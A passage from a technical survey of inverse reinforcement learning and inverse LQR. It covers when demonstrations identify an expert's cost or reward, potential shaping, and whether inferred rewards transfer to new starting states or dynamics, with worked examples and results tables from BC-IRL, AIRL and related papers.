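where the semicolon separates the rows of Q*. There are no linear terms, and only Q is unknown. The expert looks 10 steps ahead, and the data are 8 state-action pairs from one run starting at (2, −0.5). In a second condition, they add random errors to the recorded actions, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the actions' root-mean-square size. The recorded states are exact in both conditions.

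Inverse receding-horizon LQR searches for the Q that yields first actions closest to those in the record. The baselines are the same two as in the previous section. Inverse LQR assumes a single plan whose gain changes as the end approaches, and policy fitting estimates only the gain M. Each method then predicts the first action an expert would take from each of 1,000 unseen states, where the expert has the same cost but looks only 4 or 2 steps ahead. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

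| Method | Horizon 4, exact | Horizon 2, exact | Horizon 4, noisy | Horizon 2, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse receding-horizon LQR | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Inverse LQR | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Policy fitting | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

With exact data, the inferred objective has less than a quarter of the fitted policy's error. This advantage comes from the change of horizon. The first two recorded states span the plane, so with exact data and a horizon of 10, the fitted policy and any compatible objective would predict every new start perfectly. Because no start lies outside that span, the experiment does not test such starts.

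The fitted policy goes wrong at shorter horizons because it still uses the coefficients for horizon 10. Solving the control problem with the true weights gives the expert's action at horizon 10 as −(3.73 × position + 3.62 × velocity). The coefficients fall to 3.05 and 3.42 at horizon 4, and to 1.95 and 2.97 at horizon 2, because an expert with less time ahead gains less from correcting its position. Solving the problem again with an inferred Q adjusts the coefficients to the new horizon.

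The adjustment is imperfect even with exact data, because Q is not identifiable here. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has three unknown entries, but the rule has only mn = 2 numbers. The recovered Q differed from the true Q by 0.24 (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries). No data recorded at horizon 10 could have removed this error, which matters only because the horizon changes.

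The noisy results are harder to interpret because all six errors are lower than with exact data. The errors of inverse LQR fall by about half, which puts it marginally ahead at horizon 2. Jin and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to noise masking the difference between the two planning models. With exact data, inverse LQR could not fit the training actions perfectly, leaving a root-mean-square error of 0.07. But masking that misfit does not explain why its predictions improve. The results come from a single run, so chance may be responsible. Repeating the test with many noise samples and several starting states would show whether it is.

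### Complete trajectories can reveal more

Earlier work on identifiability assumed that the expert carries out a complete plan. In *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) study an expert with a fixed finishing time, known dynamics, R equal to the identity matrix and no separate cost on the final state. The gain changes from step to step because the expert has less time left at each one. They prove that the full sequence of gains determines Q uniquely if the trajectory has at least n + 2 states, the matrix A is invertible, and the actions can steer the system in every direction.

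The proof works backwards from the finishing time. Suppose Q and Q + Δ produce the same gains at every step. Near the finishing time, equal gains require BᵀΔ = 0. One step earlier they require BᵀAᵀΔ = 0, then Bᵀ(Aᵀ)²Δ = 0, and so on. If the actions can steer the system to any state, these equations together imply Δ = 0.

The recorded trajectories must still cover enough directions to reveal the gains. Zhang and colleagues show that n runs are enough if their second-to-last states are linearly independent. Fewer runs can be enough if the equations they give have full rank. M runs of N states each give M(N − 2)m equations, and there must be at least as many equations as the n(n + 1)/2 unknowns in Q. For the cart with momentum, one complete run of five states gives three equations for three unknowns, but the replanning expert's record never gives more than two independent equations.

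Requiring that Q never assign a negative cost can also rule out candidates. In an example with three state components, a line of matrices satisfies the equations from a single run of 15 states, but only the true Q meets this requirement.

A follow-up, *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022), extends identifiability to costs with linear state terms and to matrices Q that reward some deviations instead of penalising them. The proof again needs coverage, which here means that starting states can lie in any direction from the origin.

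If the task never ends, the gain is constant and this extra information disappears. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, prove that Q is then always identifiable when there are as many action components as state components. With fewer action components, it is never identifiable if the true Q penalises every nonzero state. Their example of the ambiguity amounts to a cart with velocity v and position s, where the next velocity is v + u and the next position is s + v. For any small positive α, these two costs produce the same actions from every start:

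s² + u² and s² + α(v² + 2vs) + u².

This is because v² + 2vs = (s + v)² − s², the next squared position minus the present one. Summed over a run, the intermediate positions cancel, leaving α times the last squared position minus the first. With no finishing time, the cart settles at zero and the expert can't change the starting position, so the additional term doesn't affect the actions. With a finishing time, the expert can influence the last position, which remains in the sum as an extra penalty. This changes the gains near the end, so the two costs can be distinguished from a complete trajectory.

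Zhang and Ringh consider the right gain sufficient to predict behaviour at an unchanged horizon, even if Q is wrong. They also argue that estimating the gain through an objective should be more accurate than fitting it freely, because not every matrix is the gain of an optimal controller. Inferring an objective would then help with noisy data even if only the starting state changed.

All these results assume known dynamics. If the dynamics are unknown, demonstrations with a constant gain can't identify them either. For example, when a cart at position x applies the control u = −0.618x, its next position is 0.382x whether it obeys x + u or 2x + 2.618u. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, show that a finishing time can resolve this ambiguity too. When the gain K(t) varies enough, the analyst can separate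 A from B using the changes in A − BK(t). Their proof assumes that the starting states span the state space and that the final cost is a known multiple of the running state cost.

Yu and colleagues also use three indices to measure how close the data are to failing. The first measures how well the recorded states cover every direction, the second how much the gain varies, and the third how strongly a change in the cost weights would violate the optimality conditions. The error bounds grow rapidly as any index approaches zero. With noisy data, it is therefore not enough for the starting states to span the state space. If they lie almost on one line, the other directions are still poorly determined.

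When the dynamics are nonlinear, the expert's rule is generally not affine, so a few well-chosen states no longer determine it everywhere. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) therefore assume in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* that demonstrations can start anywhere in the state space.

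## Does the same hold in general decision problems?

In a linear system with quadratic costs, a few recorded states determine the expert's first action at every state in their affine hull. A general Markov decision process has no such geometry, since its states may be the cells of a maze or the stages of an illness.

A new start is still a milder change than new dynamics. For an expert who optimises exactly, the value of an action satisfies

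Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the most the expert can expect to earn from there, and γ is the discount factor. The starting state appears nowhere in this equation. Solving it gives the best action in every state at once, and the start only determines which of those actions the expert will need. New dynamics change the distribution of s′, and with it the expectation and possibly every choice. An inferred reward can therefore contain errors that cancel from every start under the old dynamics and stop cancelling under new ones.

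### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which distances such as EPIC remove before comparing rewards, produces errors of this kind. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

All the intermediate potentials cancel. The final term is zero if every run ends at an exit with zero potential, and it tends to zero if runs never end, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the expert does after s₀. Since s₀ can be any state, shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action a, so exact optimisers and softmax experts both behave as before from any start. The extra cost in the previous section, the next squared position minus the current squared position,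 was shaping with a discount of 1.

A small example shows what happens when the dynamics change. From state S, moving left earns a reward of 1 and leads to L, while moving right earns 0 and leads to R. The only move from L or R is to an exit, which gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 1. R has a potential of 2, and every other state has a potential of 0.

| Reward | Left at S | Right at S | Exit from L | Exit from R | Total for left | Total for right |
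|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Both rewards give the same totals, so under either one an exact optimiser goes left and a softmax expert with σ = 1 goes left 73% of the time.

Suppose the two actions then swap destinations, so that left leads to R and right leads to L. Under the true reward, left still earns 1 and right 0. Under the shaped reward, left earns 1 − 2 = −1 and right earns 2. Demonstrations under the original dynamics cannot distinguish the two rewards, so an analyst could recover the shaped one and expect the softmax expert to go left only 5% of the time, when it would still do so 73% of the time.

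### Softmax experts and exact optimisers

A softmax expert chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ), where V now includes a bonus for varied choices. Taking logarithms and substituting the equation for Q gives

r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) builds on a converse result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues. For any function V, this formula gives a reward that makes π the softmax policy and V its value. Knowing the policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined, which is why the count in the first section fell 10 short for a problem with 10 states.

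If two analysts choose V₁ and V₂, their rewards differ only by shaping with the potential V₂ − V₁. All compatible rewards therefore predict the same behaviour wherever the analyst knows the expert's choice probabilities. A softmax expert also tries every action occasionally, so enough runs from one start will cover every state reachable from it.

For an exact optimiser, the choices reveal less. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give the corresponding formula for problems with a fixed number of steps. Leaving out the step index, it is

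r(s, a) = −A(s, a) + V(s) − E[V(s′)],

where A is zero for the expert's own actions and can be any non-negative number for the others. The softmax expert's probabilities determine the first term of the reward, whereas an exact optimiser's choices show only that the alternatives are no better. In the example, going left reveals that right does not earn more, but not by how much it falls short.

Setting A to zero everywhere gives the zero reward and its shaped versions, none of which predicts anything. In practice, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, a linear-programming solver may return a constant reward, depending on its objective and how it breaks ties. Requiring A to be strictly positive for the actions the expert rejects removes the ties between chosen and rejected actions in visited states. The inferred reward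 then predicts the expert's choices in those states, even if the sizes of A are wrong.

### Starts the expert never reached

Neither assumption about the expert helps with a state that is missing from the data. We can add a state N to the example, with an action up that leads to S and an action down that leads to R. No run from S enters N, so runs from S don't constrain the rewards for up and down, however many we observe, and a reward compatible with the data can make either action better.

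Restricting the form of the reward can make behaviour at one state informative about behaviour at another. Suppose the reward is w on paved roads and 0 elsewhere, and that left at S and up at N are both paved while right and down are not. If the analyst knows that σ = 1, the softmax expert's odds at S give w = 1, and the same weight then predicts the expert's odds at N. This prediction assumes that the expert cares about paving in the same way everywhere.

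Researchers call the set of all compatible rewards the feasible reward set, and they disagree about whether its definition should cover states like N. Alberto Metelli and colleagues' original 2021 definition requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, object that a fixed set of recordings contains no expert choices in states the expert never reaches. They require only that the expert's policy earn the highest expected total reward from the demonstrated initial-state distribution, and they prove that this amounts to optimality in the states the expert reaches. A policy trained on such a reward may act differently elsewhere, which they consider irrelevant because the policy never goes there. That argument assumes the starting states stay the same, so it doesn't apply to a run that starts at N.

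Even this smaller requirement takes more data than the expert's own runs. To check that left is best at S, the analyst must know where right leads. Lazzati and colleagues therefore assume a second dataset, collected by a policy that may explore more widely and that sometimes takes the expert's action in every state the expert visits. If neither dataset includes an action, its consequences remain unknown however large the datasets are.

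They respond by estimating two sets, the largest learnable set inside the feasible set and the smallest learnable set that contains the feasible set. Suppose nobody has tried going right at S, which could lead to L or R. The true reward makes left optimal in both cases, so it is certainly compatible. The shaped reward makes left optimal only if right leads to R, because going right to L would earn 2. It therefore belongs in the outer set but not the inner one. Their algorithm, PIRLO, adds a margin for sampling error so that, with high probability, the inner set contains only compatible rewards and the outer set contains all of them.

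Zhao and colleagues instead bound the loss from planning with an estimated reward r̂. Let π be an optimal policy under the true reward r, and let π̂ be an optimal policy under r̂. Suppose that the two rewards give π nearly the same value, within ε, and that r̂ never exceeds r for any state and action. Then, writing V^π(r) for the value of π under r from the start,

V^π̂(r) ≥ V^π̂(r̂) ≥ V^π(r̂) ≥ V^π(r) − ε.

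The first step holds because r̂ never overstates a reward. Otherwise, π̂ might lead to a poorly recorded state that looks better than it is. Deliberately underestimating rewards that the data do not support is called pessimism.

The amount of data their offline algorithm needs depends on a concentrability coefficient, which compares how often the policy of interest visits each state and action with how often they appear in the data. If a state comes up ten times as often under the policy as in the data, its ratio is 10. From a new starting state, the expert may need to visit a state that never appears in the data. The ratio is then infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

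Lazzati and colleagues consider this coverage requirement too demanding, because anyone who has seen the expert's actions can construct a compatible reward by assigning a reward of 0 to those actions and −1 to all others. This makes the expert optimal from the old starting states, but it only encodes the actions already observed, so it can't be used to decide whether to go up or down from N.

Additional demonstrators can fill some of the gaps, even if they are imperfect. Kim and colleagues assume that the analyst has an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. Each limit excludes some rewards, and the feasible set contains those that remain. They prove that a new demonstrator always shrinks this set if its limit is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs already covered and α is the share of discounted time that the new demonstrator spends outside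 them. For example, if 50 pairs are covered and the new demonstrator spends 20% of its discounted time elsewhere, its limit must be below 0.004, on a scale where the rewards of all state-action pairs sum to 1. A demonstrator with a higher limit may also shrink the set, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The result also assumes that the limits don't exclude the true reward, which an analyst can't check from the recordings alone.

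### Planning with the centroid

If many rewards remain compatible, the analyst still has to pick one to make a prediction. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three approaches: using any compatible reward and hoping it is close to the truth, choosing the policy whose worst regret over all compatible rewards is smallest, and choosing the policy with the lowest average regret. They prefer the last, because they consider the first too optimistic and the second too cautious and often hard to compute.

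A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under their average. The analyst can therefore plan once, using the centroid of the compatible reward functions.

The feasible set is unbounded, so the analyst must choose which part of it to average over. A common choice is all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen data. They limit values and advantages instead, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight. For softmax policies, equal weight also requires a lower limit on each choice probability. The weights are equal in the original environment but may not be in a new one.

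With these limits, the centroid has a simple form after harmless rescaling:

- For an exact optimiser, it pays 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state and 0 for other actions there. In an unvisited state, every action pays 1 divided by the number of actions.
- For a softmax expert who can reach every state, it pays log π(a|s).

The exact optimiser's centroid can be recovered from little data. If the expert can reach 20 states and visits each in at least a tenth of the runs, 60 sufficiently long runs recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

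A plan made with the centroid in the original environment, from the original start, is also optimal under the expert's true reward. From a new start, the plan is an informed guess. With five actions, each step in an unvisited state earns a reward of 0.2 and each demonstrated action earns 1, so a planner that discounts future rewards only slightly heads for the recorded path and then follows it. Some experts would do that, but a driver who starts on the far side of town may have a better route.

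The guess is also debatable when the dynamics change. For the softmax expert at S, the centroid assigns a reward of −0.31 to left, −1.31 to right and 0 to either exit. After the destinations swap, it still rewards left by 1 more than right, as the true reward does. But the demonstrations, and so the centroid, would have been the same if the expert had received a reward of 1 for leaving L and nothing for the action left. That expert would go right after the swap. Similarly, when Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions in a simulated 10 × 10 grid, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left, the centroid policy largely repeated the expert's actions. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the expert cared about the actions or the destinations.

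### What transfers to new dynamics

The reward that failed when the destinations were swapped depended only on state and action. Skalse and Abate also allow the reward to depend on the next state, and their impossibility theorem concerns using demonstrations under one set of dynamics to predict behaviour under another. For each action, demonstrations can determine at most its average reward over the states it leads to. Suppose an action leads to L with probability 0.9 and to R with probability 0.1. Adding 1 to its reward for reaching L and subtracting 9 from its reward for reaching R changes neither the average nor the behaviour. If the probabilities change to 0.5 each, the same adjustment lowers the average by 4, and a larger adjustment could outweigh all the other rewards. When rewards of this kind are unrestricted, even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy in every state can't guarantee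 the right behaviour once the dynamics change. The theorem does not rule out prediction from a new starting state, because the probabilities stay the same.

Rolland and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the reward depends only on state and action, and by observing a second expert. Both experts follow softmax policies for the same reward, but their dynamics or their discount factors differ. The analyst knows both policies and both sets of dynamics exactly. The earlier formula for r applies to each policy, with a different unknown function V for each. Equating the two expressions for r gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour in their setting, so at least one number always stays undetermined.

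They prove that the reward is identifiable up to that constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the blocks

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

for all actions a has rank 2|S| − 1. Here T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the two experts' transition probabilities under action a, and |S| is the number of states. Even two experts in the same environment can be enough if their discount factors differ and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

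If the state includes a variable the expert cannot affect, such as the weather, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. Any reward for rain is the same under every policy, so it doesn't affect behaviour and can't be inferred from it. For the same reason, getting that reward wrong does no harm as long as the weather remains outside the expert's control.

Prediction therefore does not always require identifying the reward fully, and Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which two experts determine the optimal policy in a third environment even when the reward is not fully identified. In the S, L, R example, suppose a second expert demonstrates after the swap. The analyst can then rule out every shaped reward in which L and R have different potentials. Potentials of 2 at both L and R still fit, so the reward remains ambiguous, but left beats right by 1 in any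 environment where both actions lead to L or R. The ambiguity matters only when the environment changes in other ways. If right led straight to the exit, the shaped reward would give 2 for it without the later penalty of 2, and would wrongly favour it.

All this assumes that the analyst knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition is not enough when the analyst knows them only approximately. In its example there are two states, 0 and 1, and each expert earns a reward of 1 per step in state 1. Actions have no effect under the first dynamics, and one action in state 0 has a slight effect, of size β, under the second. The rank condition holds for any positive β, but when β is small both experts choose almost at random, and a reward with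 the opposite sign explains their choices almost as well as the true one. The error matters if the action in state 1 now determines whether the expert stays there. Solving this problem with a discount factor of 0.9 shows that the expert leaves state 1 about 34% of the time, while the inferred reward predicts 64%.

A measure of how much the two environments differ can replace the yes-or-no rank condition. For given dynamics, the shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, and exact data from two experts leave undetermined only what their subspaces have in common. Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the first angle between them is always zero. The second angle, θ, measures how close they come to sharing anything else, and the rank condition holds exactly when θ is positive. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, then the loss under any new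 dynamics is at most

C ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

This requires experts who give every action a positive probability, as softmax experts do, and environments in which every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. The constant C can be enormous. For a softmax expert with five actions, a discount of 0.9, rewards of size up to 1 and σ = 1, the product of just two of its factors exceeds 10¹⁷. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that their conditions cover the worst case. In practice, the bound is more useful for showing what affects the loss than for predicting its size.

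A grid world experiment with random gusts also tested the role of the angle. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the inferred reward then transferred better both to a south wind and to a windless grid with permuted actions.

With a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee approximate transfer only to similar dynamics. Their bound has one term for imperfect fitting and another that grows with the largest angle between the old and new shaping subspaces. These subspaces don't depend on the starting state, so if only the start changes, the angle is zero and only the fitting term remains. This result relies on the condition that every policy visits every state, which rules out starts like N. Zhao and colleagues also limit their transfer guarantee to similar environments. For exact optimisers, Schlaginhaufen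 and Kamgarpour expect comparable guarantees to be difficult to obtain without further restrictions on the reward.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If varied environments reveal more about the reward, an analyst who can collect only a limited number of demonstrations should choose the environments carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the analyst picks from a fixed list of environments and asks the expert to demonstrate in one at a time. Each environment includes an initial-state distribution, so the environments can differ in their starting states as well as their dynamics. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change the starting state by moving an object before the next demonstration.

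The method assumes a softmax expert with a known σ and a reward that is linear in known features. For each environment, it calculates how much the expert's policy would change if the reward weights moved slightly in each direction. Some directions have no effect on the policy because they are potential shaping or affect only unreachable states. Demonstrations in that environment provide no information about these directions.

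As a warm-up, the analyst goes through the list in turn until the estimate of the reward is reliable enough. The analyst then records each demonstration in the environment that would add the most information relative to what earlier ones supplied. After the warm-up, the worst loss across the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are on the list. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which measures how much behaviour there depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. Further demonstrations can't reduce this term, so only a different list would help. A new start like N adds to the term if the features leave the choice there undetermined.

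Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training list had ten environments. In the even lists, the environments all differed from one another by similar amounts, while the uneven lists mixed near-duplicates with outliers. Every method used 100 demonstrated runs. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions.

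| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Direct imitation from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice made little difference when every environment was about equally informative, but it reduced the loss by about a third on lists where informativeness varied. The version without a warm-up did best, although the theorem does not cover it. Its advantage was larger in a second test with 100 small mazes, where it needed 20 runs to match the result of taking the mazes in turn for 100 runs. It often selected unsolvable mazes. Because every goal in them was blocked, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable cells had the same reward.

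Inferred objectives did less well in the last two rows of the table. When the demonstrations came from only one environment, inferring a reward and solving the problem again did worse on unseen dynamics than copying the expert's actions.

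## What have experiments with new starts found?

Demonstrations don't determine the reward in states the expert never reached, but a trained reward function still assigns values to those states, and a policy trained from a new start depends on them. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that when neural networks represent the reward, methods based on the maximum-entropy model tend to put high reward along the demonstrated paths and give a learner little guidance elsewhere.

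### Why reward collects around the demonstrations

Maximum-entropy training looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose the reward is a separate number r(s) for each state. With σ = 1, the log-probability of a demonstration changes with r(s) at the rate

(visits to s in the demonstration) − (expected visits to s under the model).

Training therefore raises the reward in states the expert visits more often than the model does, and lowers it in states the model visits more often. In a state the expert never visits, the reward can only fall or stay the same.

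In a hypothetical example, the cart moves along a row of seven cells, numbered −3 to 3, with the parking mark at 0. It starts at 3 and makes five moves. On each move it can go one cell left, go one cell right or stay put, and moving right from 3 leaves it at 3. The expert goes straight to 0 and stays there. While the reward is zero everywhere, the model moves at random.

| Cell | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
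|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's visits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's expected visits | 0 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.181 | 0.617 | 1.630 | 3.531 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.004 | −0.037 | 2.819 | 0.383 | −0.630 | −2.531 |

The first training step changes each cell's reward in proportion to the last row. On the demonstrated side, the reward now rises at every step from cell 3 to cell 0. On the other side, it falls slightly from cell −3 to cell −1, because a cart wandering from 3 reaches −1 more often than −2 and cannot reach −3 in five moves. Starting from −3, a planner that knows the whole table would still find the high reward at 0, given enough moves. A trial-and-error learner would detect almost no change in reward until it happened to reach 0.

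A neural network does not store a separate reward for each state, so raising the reward in one state also changes it in others. Szot and colleagues still found the same pattern in adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the policy's and derives the reward from that classifier.

### Training the reward through the policy

BC-IRL, short for behavioural cloning IRL, adjusts the reward according to what a policy learns from it. Each round has three steps:

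1. Run the current policy and improve it by a step of reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. At the demonstrated states, measure the squared difference between the improved policy's actions and the expert's.
3. Change the reward so that the same step of learning would have made that difference smaller.

The third step needs the chain rule. If ψ stands for the reward's parameters, θ′ for the improved policy's and L for the squared difference, then

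∂L/∂ψ = ∂L/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂ψ.

The second factor exists because the formula for the policy update includes the reward. In the simplest version, the update makes each action more or less likely according to the total reward that followed it.

If we solve the regulator fully instead of taking one step, we can see which way to correct q. An analyst who guesses q = 4 gets k = 0.828, while the expert has k = 0.618. At x = 1 the squared difference is 0.044, and it grows with q at a rate of about 0.013, so the analyst lowers q until q reaches 1. Solving a robot task from scratch after every reward change would take too long, so BC-IRL makes one policy update per reward update and carries the policy over to the next round.

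The policy update uses states the policy reaches while exploring, including states far from any demonstration. Szot and colleagues argue that the reward must give useful guidance in those states too, or the policy will not learn to match the expert. Exploration still begins at the training starts, so this argument covers only the states a learner reaches from those starts.

The method cannot be used with popular algorithms such as soft actor-critic, whose policy updates use learned value estimates instead of the reward directly. Its success also depends on the learning rates. On the robot-arm task described below, success in the demonstrated setting was at least 0.96 when the policy and reward both had low learning rates, but never above 0.64 when the policy's rate was 0.01 or more.

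### A test that changed only the starts

In the simplest experiment, a point must reach the centre of a square in five moves. There were four demonstrations, one from each corner. Szot and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it, first from the old starts and then from new ones that did not overlap with them. The table gives the squared distance from the centre at the end of a run, averaged over three random seeds.

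| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |

All the baselines build on the maximum-entropy model, but they failed in different ways. Guided cost learning, which estimates the normalising constant Z from sampled runs, produced a perfect policy during training, but its reward could not train another such policy even from the old starts. The exact method, which computes Z on a grid, also lost most of its accuracy from the old starts. Only AIRL and f-IRL, which matches the distribution of visited states, did well from the old starts and much worse from the new ones.

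The experiment used only three seeds. From the new starts, the standard errors for AIRL (0.78) and exact maximum entropy (0.62) were larger than their averages, so the experiment does not establish that BC-IRL beats either method. BC-IRL clearly beats f-IRL and guided cost learning.

The failures also depend on how long the new policy trains. The scores above come from 5 million steps. After 15 million, AIRL's reward brought the point to within 0.08 of the goal from the new starts. Its high-reward region formed an X along the four demonstrated paths, with the arms crossing at the goal, so a policy that trained for longer eventually got there. BC-IRL's reward sloped towards the centre from everywhere. Much of the difference between the two therefore lies in how easily a learner can use the reward, and an exact solver would narrow it. The scores also measure only where a run ended. A point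 that moved to the nearest arm of the X and then followed it to the centre would score well, though an expert might have gone straight there.

A harder version put an obstacle in the way and supplied 100 demonstrations, all from the top right-hand corner. BC-IRL's own policy ended at 0.08, a new policy from the old starts at 0.62 and a new policy from the new starts at 0.79. Retraining again caused most of the decline in performance. Exact maximum entropy reached 0.83 from the new starts, which is indistinguishable from BC-IRL's 0.79 because that figure has a standard error of 0.65. The obstacle task was solvable, since a handwritten reward for each reduction in distance to the goal trained better policies than BC-IRL's learned reward.

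### Robot arms, with new starts and new goals

Szot and colleagues' larger test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints that had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target in 20 steps. The targets in the 100 demonstrations lay in a cube with 20 cm sides. One series of tests enlarged this cube. The tables in *BC-IRL* label that series "start distribution", although only the targets were more spread out. A second series changed both the starting positions and the targets, and excluded the regions used in training. Neither series measured the arm's success rate from new starts alone.

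| Method | Demonstrated setting | Wider goals, 40 cm | Wider goals, 55 cm | New starts and goals, 40 cm | New starts and goals, 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, new policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| AIRL reward, new policy | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| BC-IRL policy, unchanged | – | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| AIRL policy, unchanged | – | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
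| Direct imitation | – | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | – | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

These goals differ from the moved parking mark in the first section because nobody told the analyst the mark's new position. The arm's reward depends only on the state, and the target moves between runs, so the state must include the target's position. A new target is therefore formally a new starting state, but it differs from an unfamiliar arm position and could cause different errors.

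When the range of goals was moderately wider, new policies trained on either of the rewards learned from the same demonstrations did much better than imitation policies. In the widest region, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward kept their advantage, but those trained on AIRL's reward did no better than direct imitation and slightly worse than AIRL's original policy. The comparison favours the learned rewards in one respect, because the new policies could practise in the new setting and the imitation policies could not.

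More demonstrations from the same region made little difference. In the 55 cm cube with wider goals, BC-IRL succeeded in 69% of runs after five demonstrations, 56% after 25 and 76% after 100. With standard deviations of 12 to 19 percentage points, the differences may be due to chance. The number of demonstrations mattered less than where they were, as in linear systems, where extra exact observations inside the affine hull of the earlier ones add no information.

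Starting from the old policy could even lower the success rate. In the second series, Szot and colleagues fine-tuned AIRL's policy on AIRL's reward, and it succeeded 5% of the time with goals in a 25 cm cube, while a policy trained from scratch on the same reward succeeded 100% of the time. This did not happen with BC-IRL. The result is another reason to discard the old policy before testing a reward.

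Their third task comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting state. A three-fingered device must bring each fingertip to a target, and the only demonstration starts from one set of joint positions. The tests drew starts from around those positions, with a spread of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. BC-IRL's final error rose from 0.002 in the demonstrated setting to between 0.0061 and 0.0065 at every spread, and AIRL's rose from 0.007 to about 0.012. The errors did not grow with the spread, so distance from the demonstrated start is unlikely to explain the increase. The new policies trained for only 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 during reward learning, which may explain part of it.

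In all three tasks, the demonstrator was a policy trained on a handwritten reward with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm that the inference methods used. Human demonstrators would not match that algorithm so closely.

### Rewards that ignore the habits of individual experts

A learned reward can also fail because it records how particular experts behaved instead of what they were all trying to do. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep each expert's demonstrations separate and add a penalty during training. In their maximum-entropy version, the penalty for expert e is

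‖ E_e[φ] − E_model[φ] ‖²,

the squared difference between that expert's average features and the model's. The features φ come from a neural network, and the penalty changes the network.

Suppose three experts reach the same goal by different routes of equal length. A feature that marks the northern route has a high average for one expert and zero for the others, so no single model can match all three. The penalty favours features like the number of steps, which has the same average for every expert. Ovinnikov and colleagues call the result causally invariant, on the assumption that differences between experts act like interventions on one underlying process.

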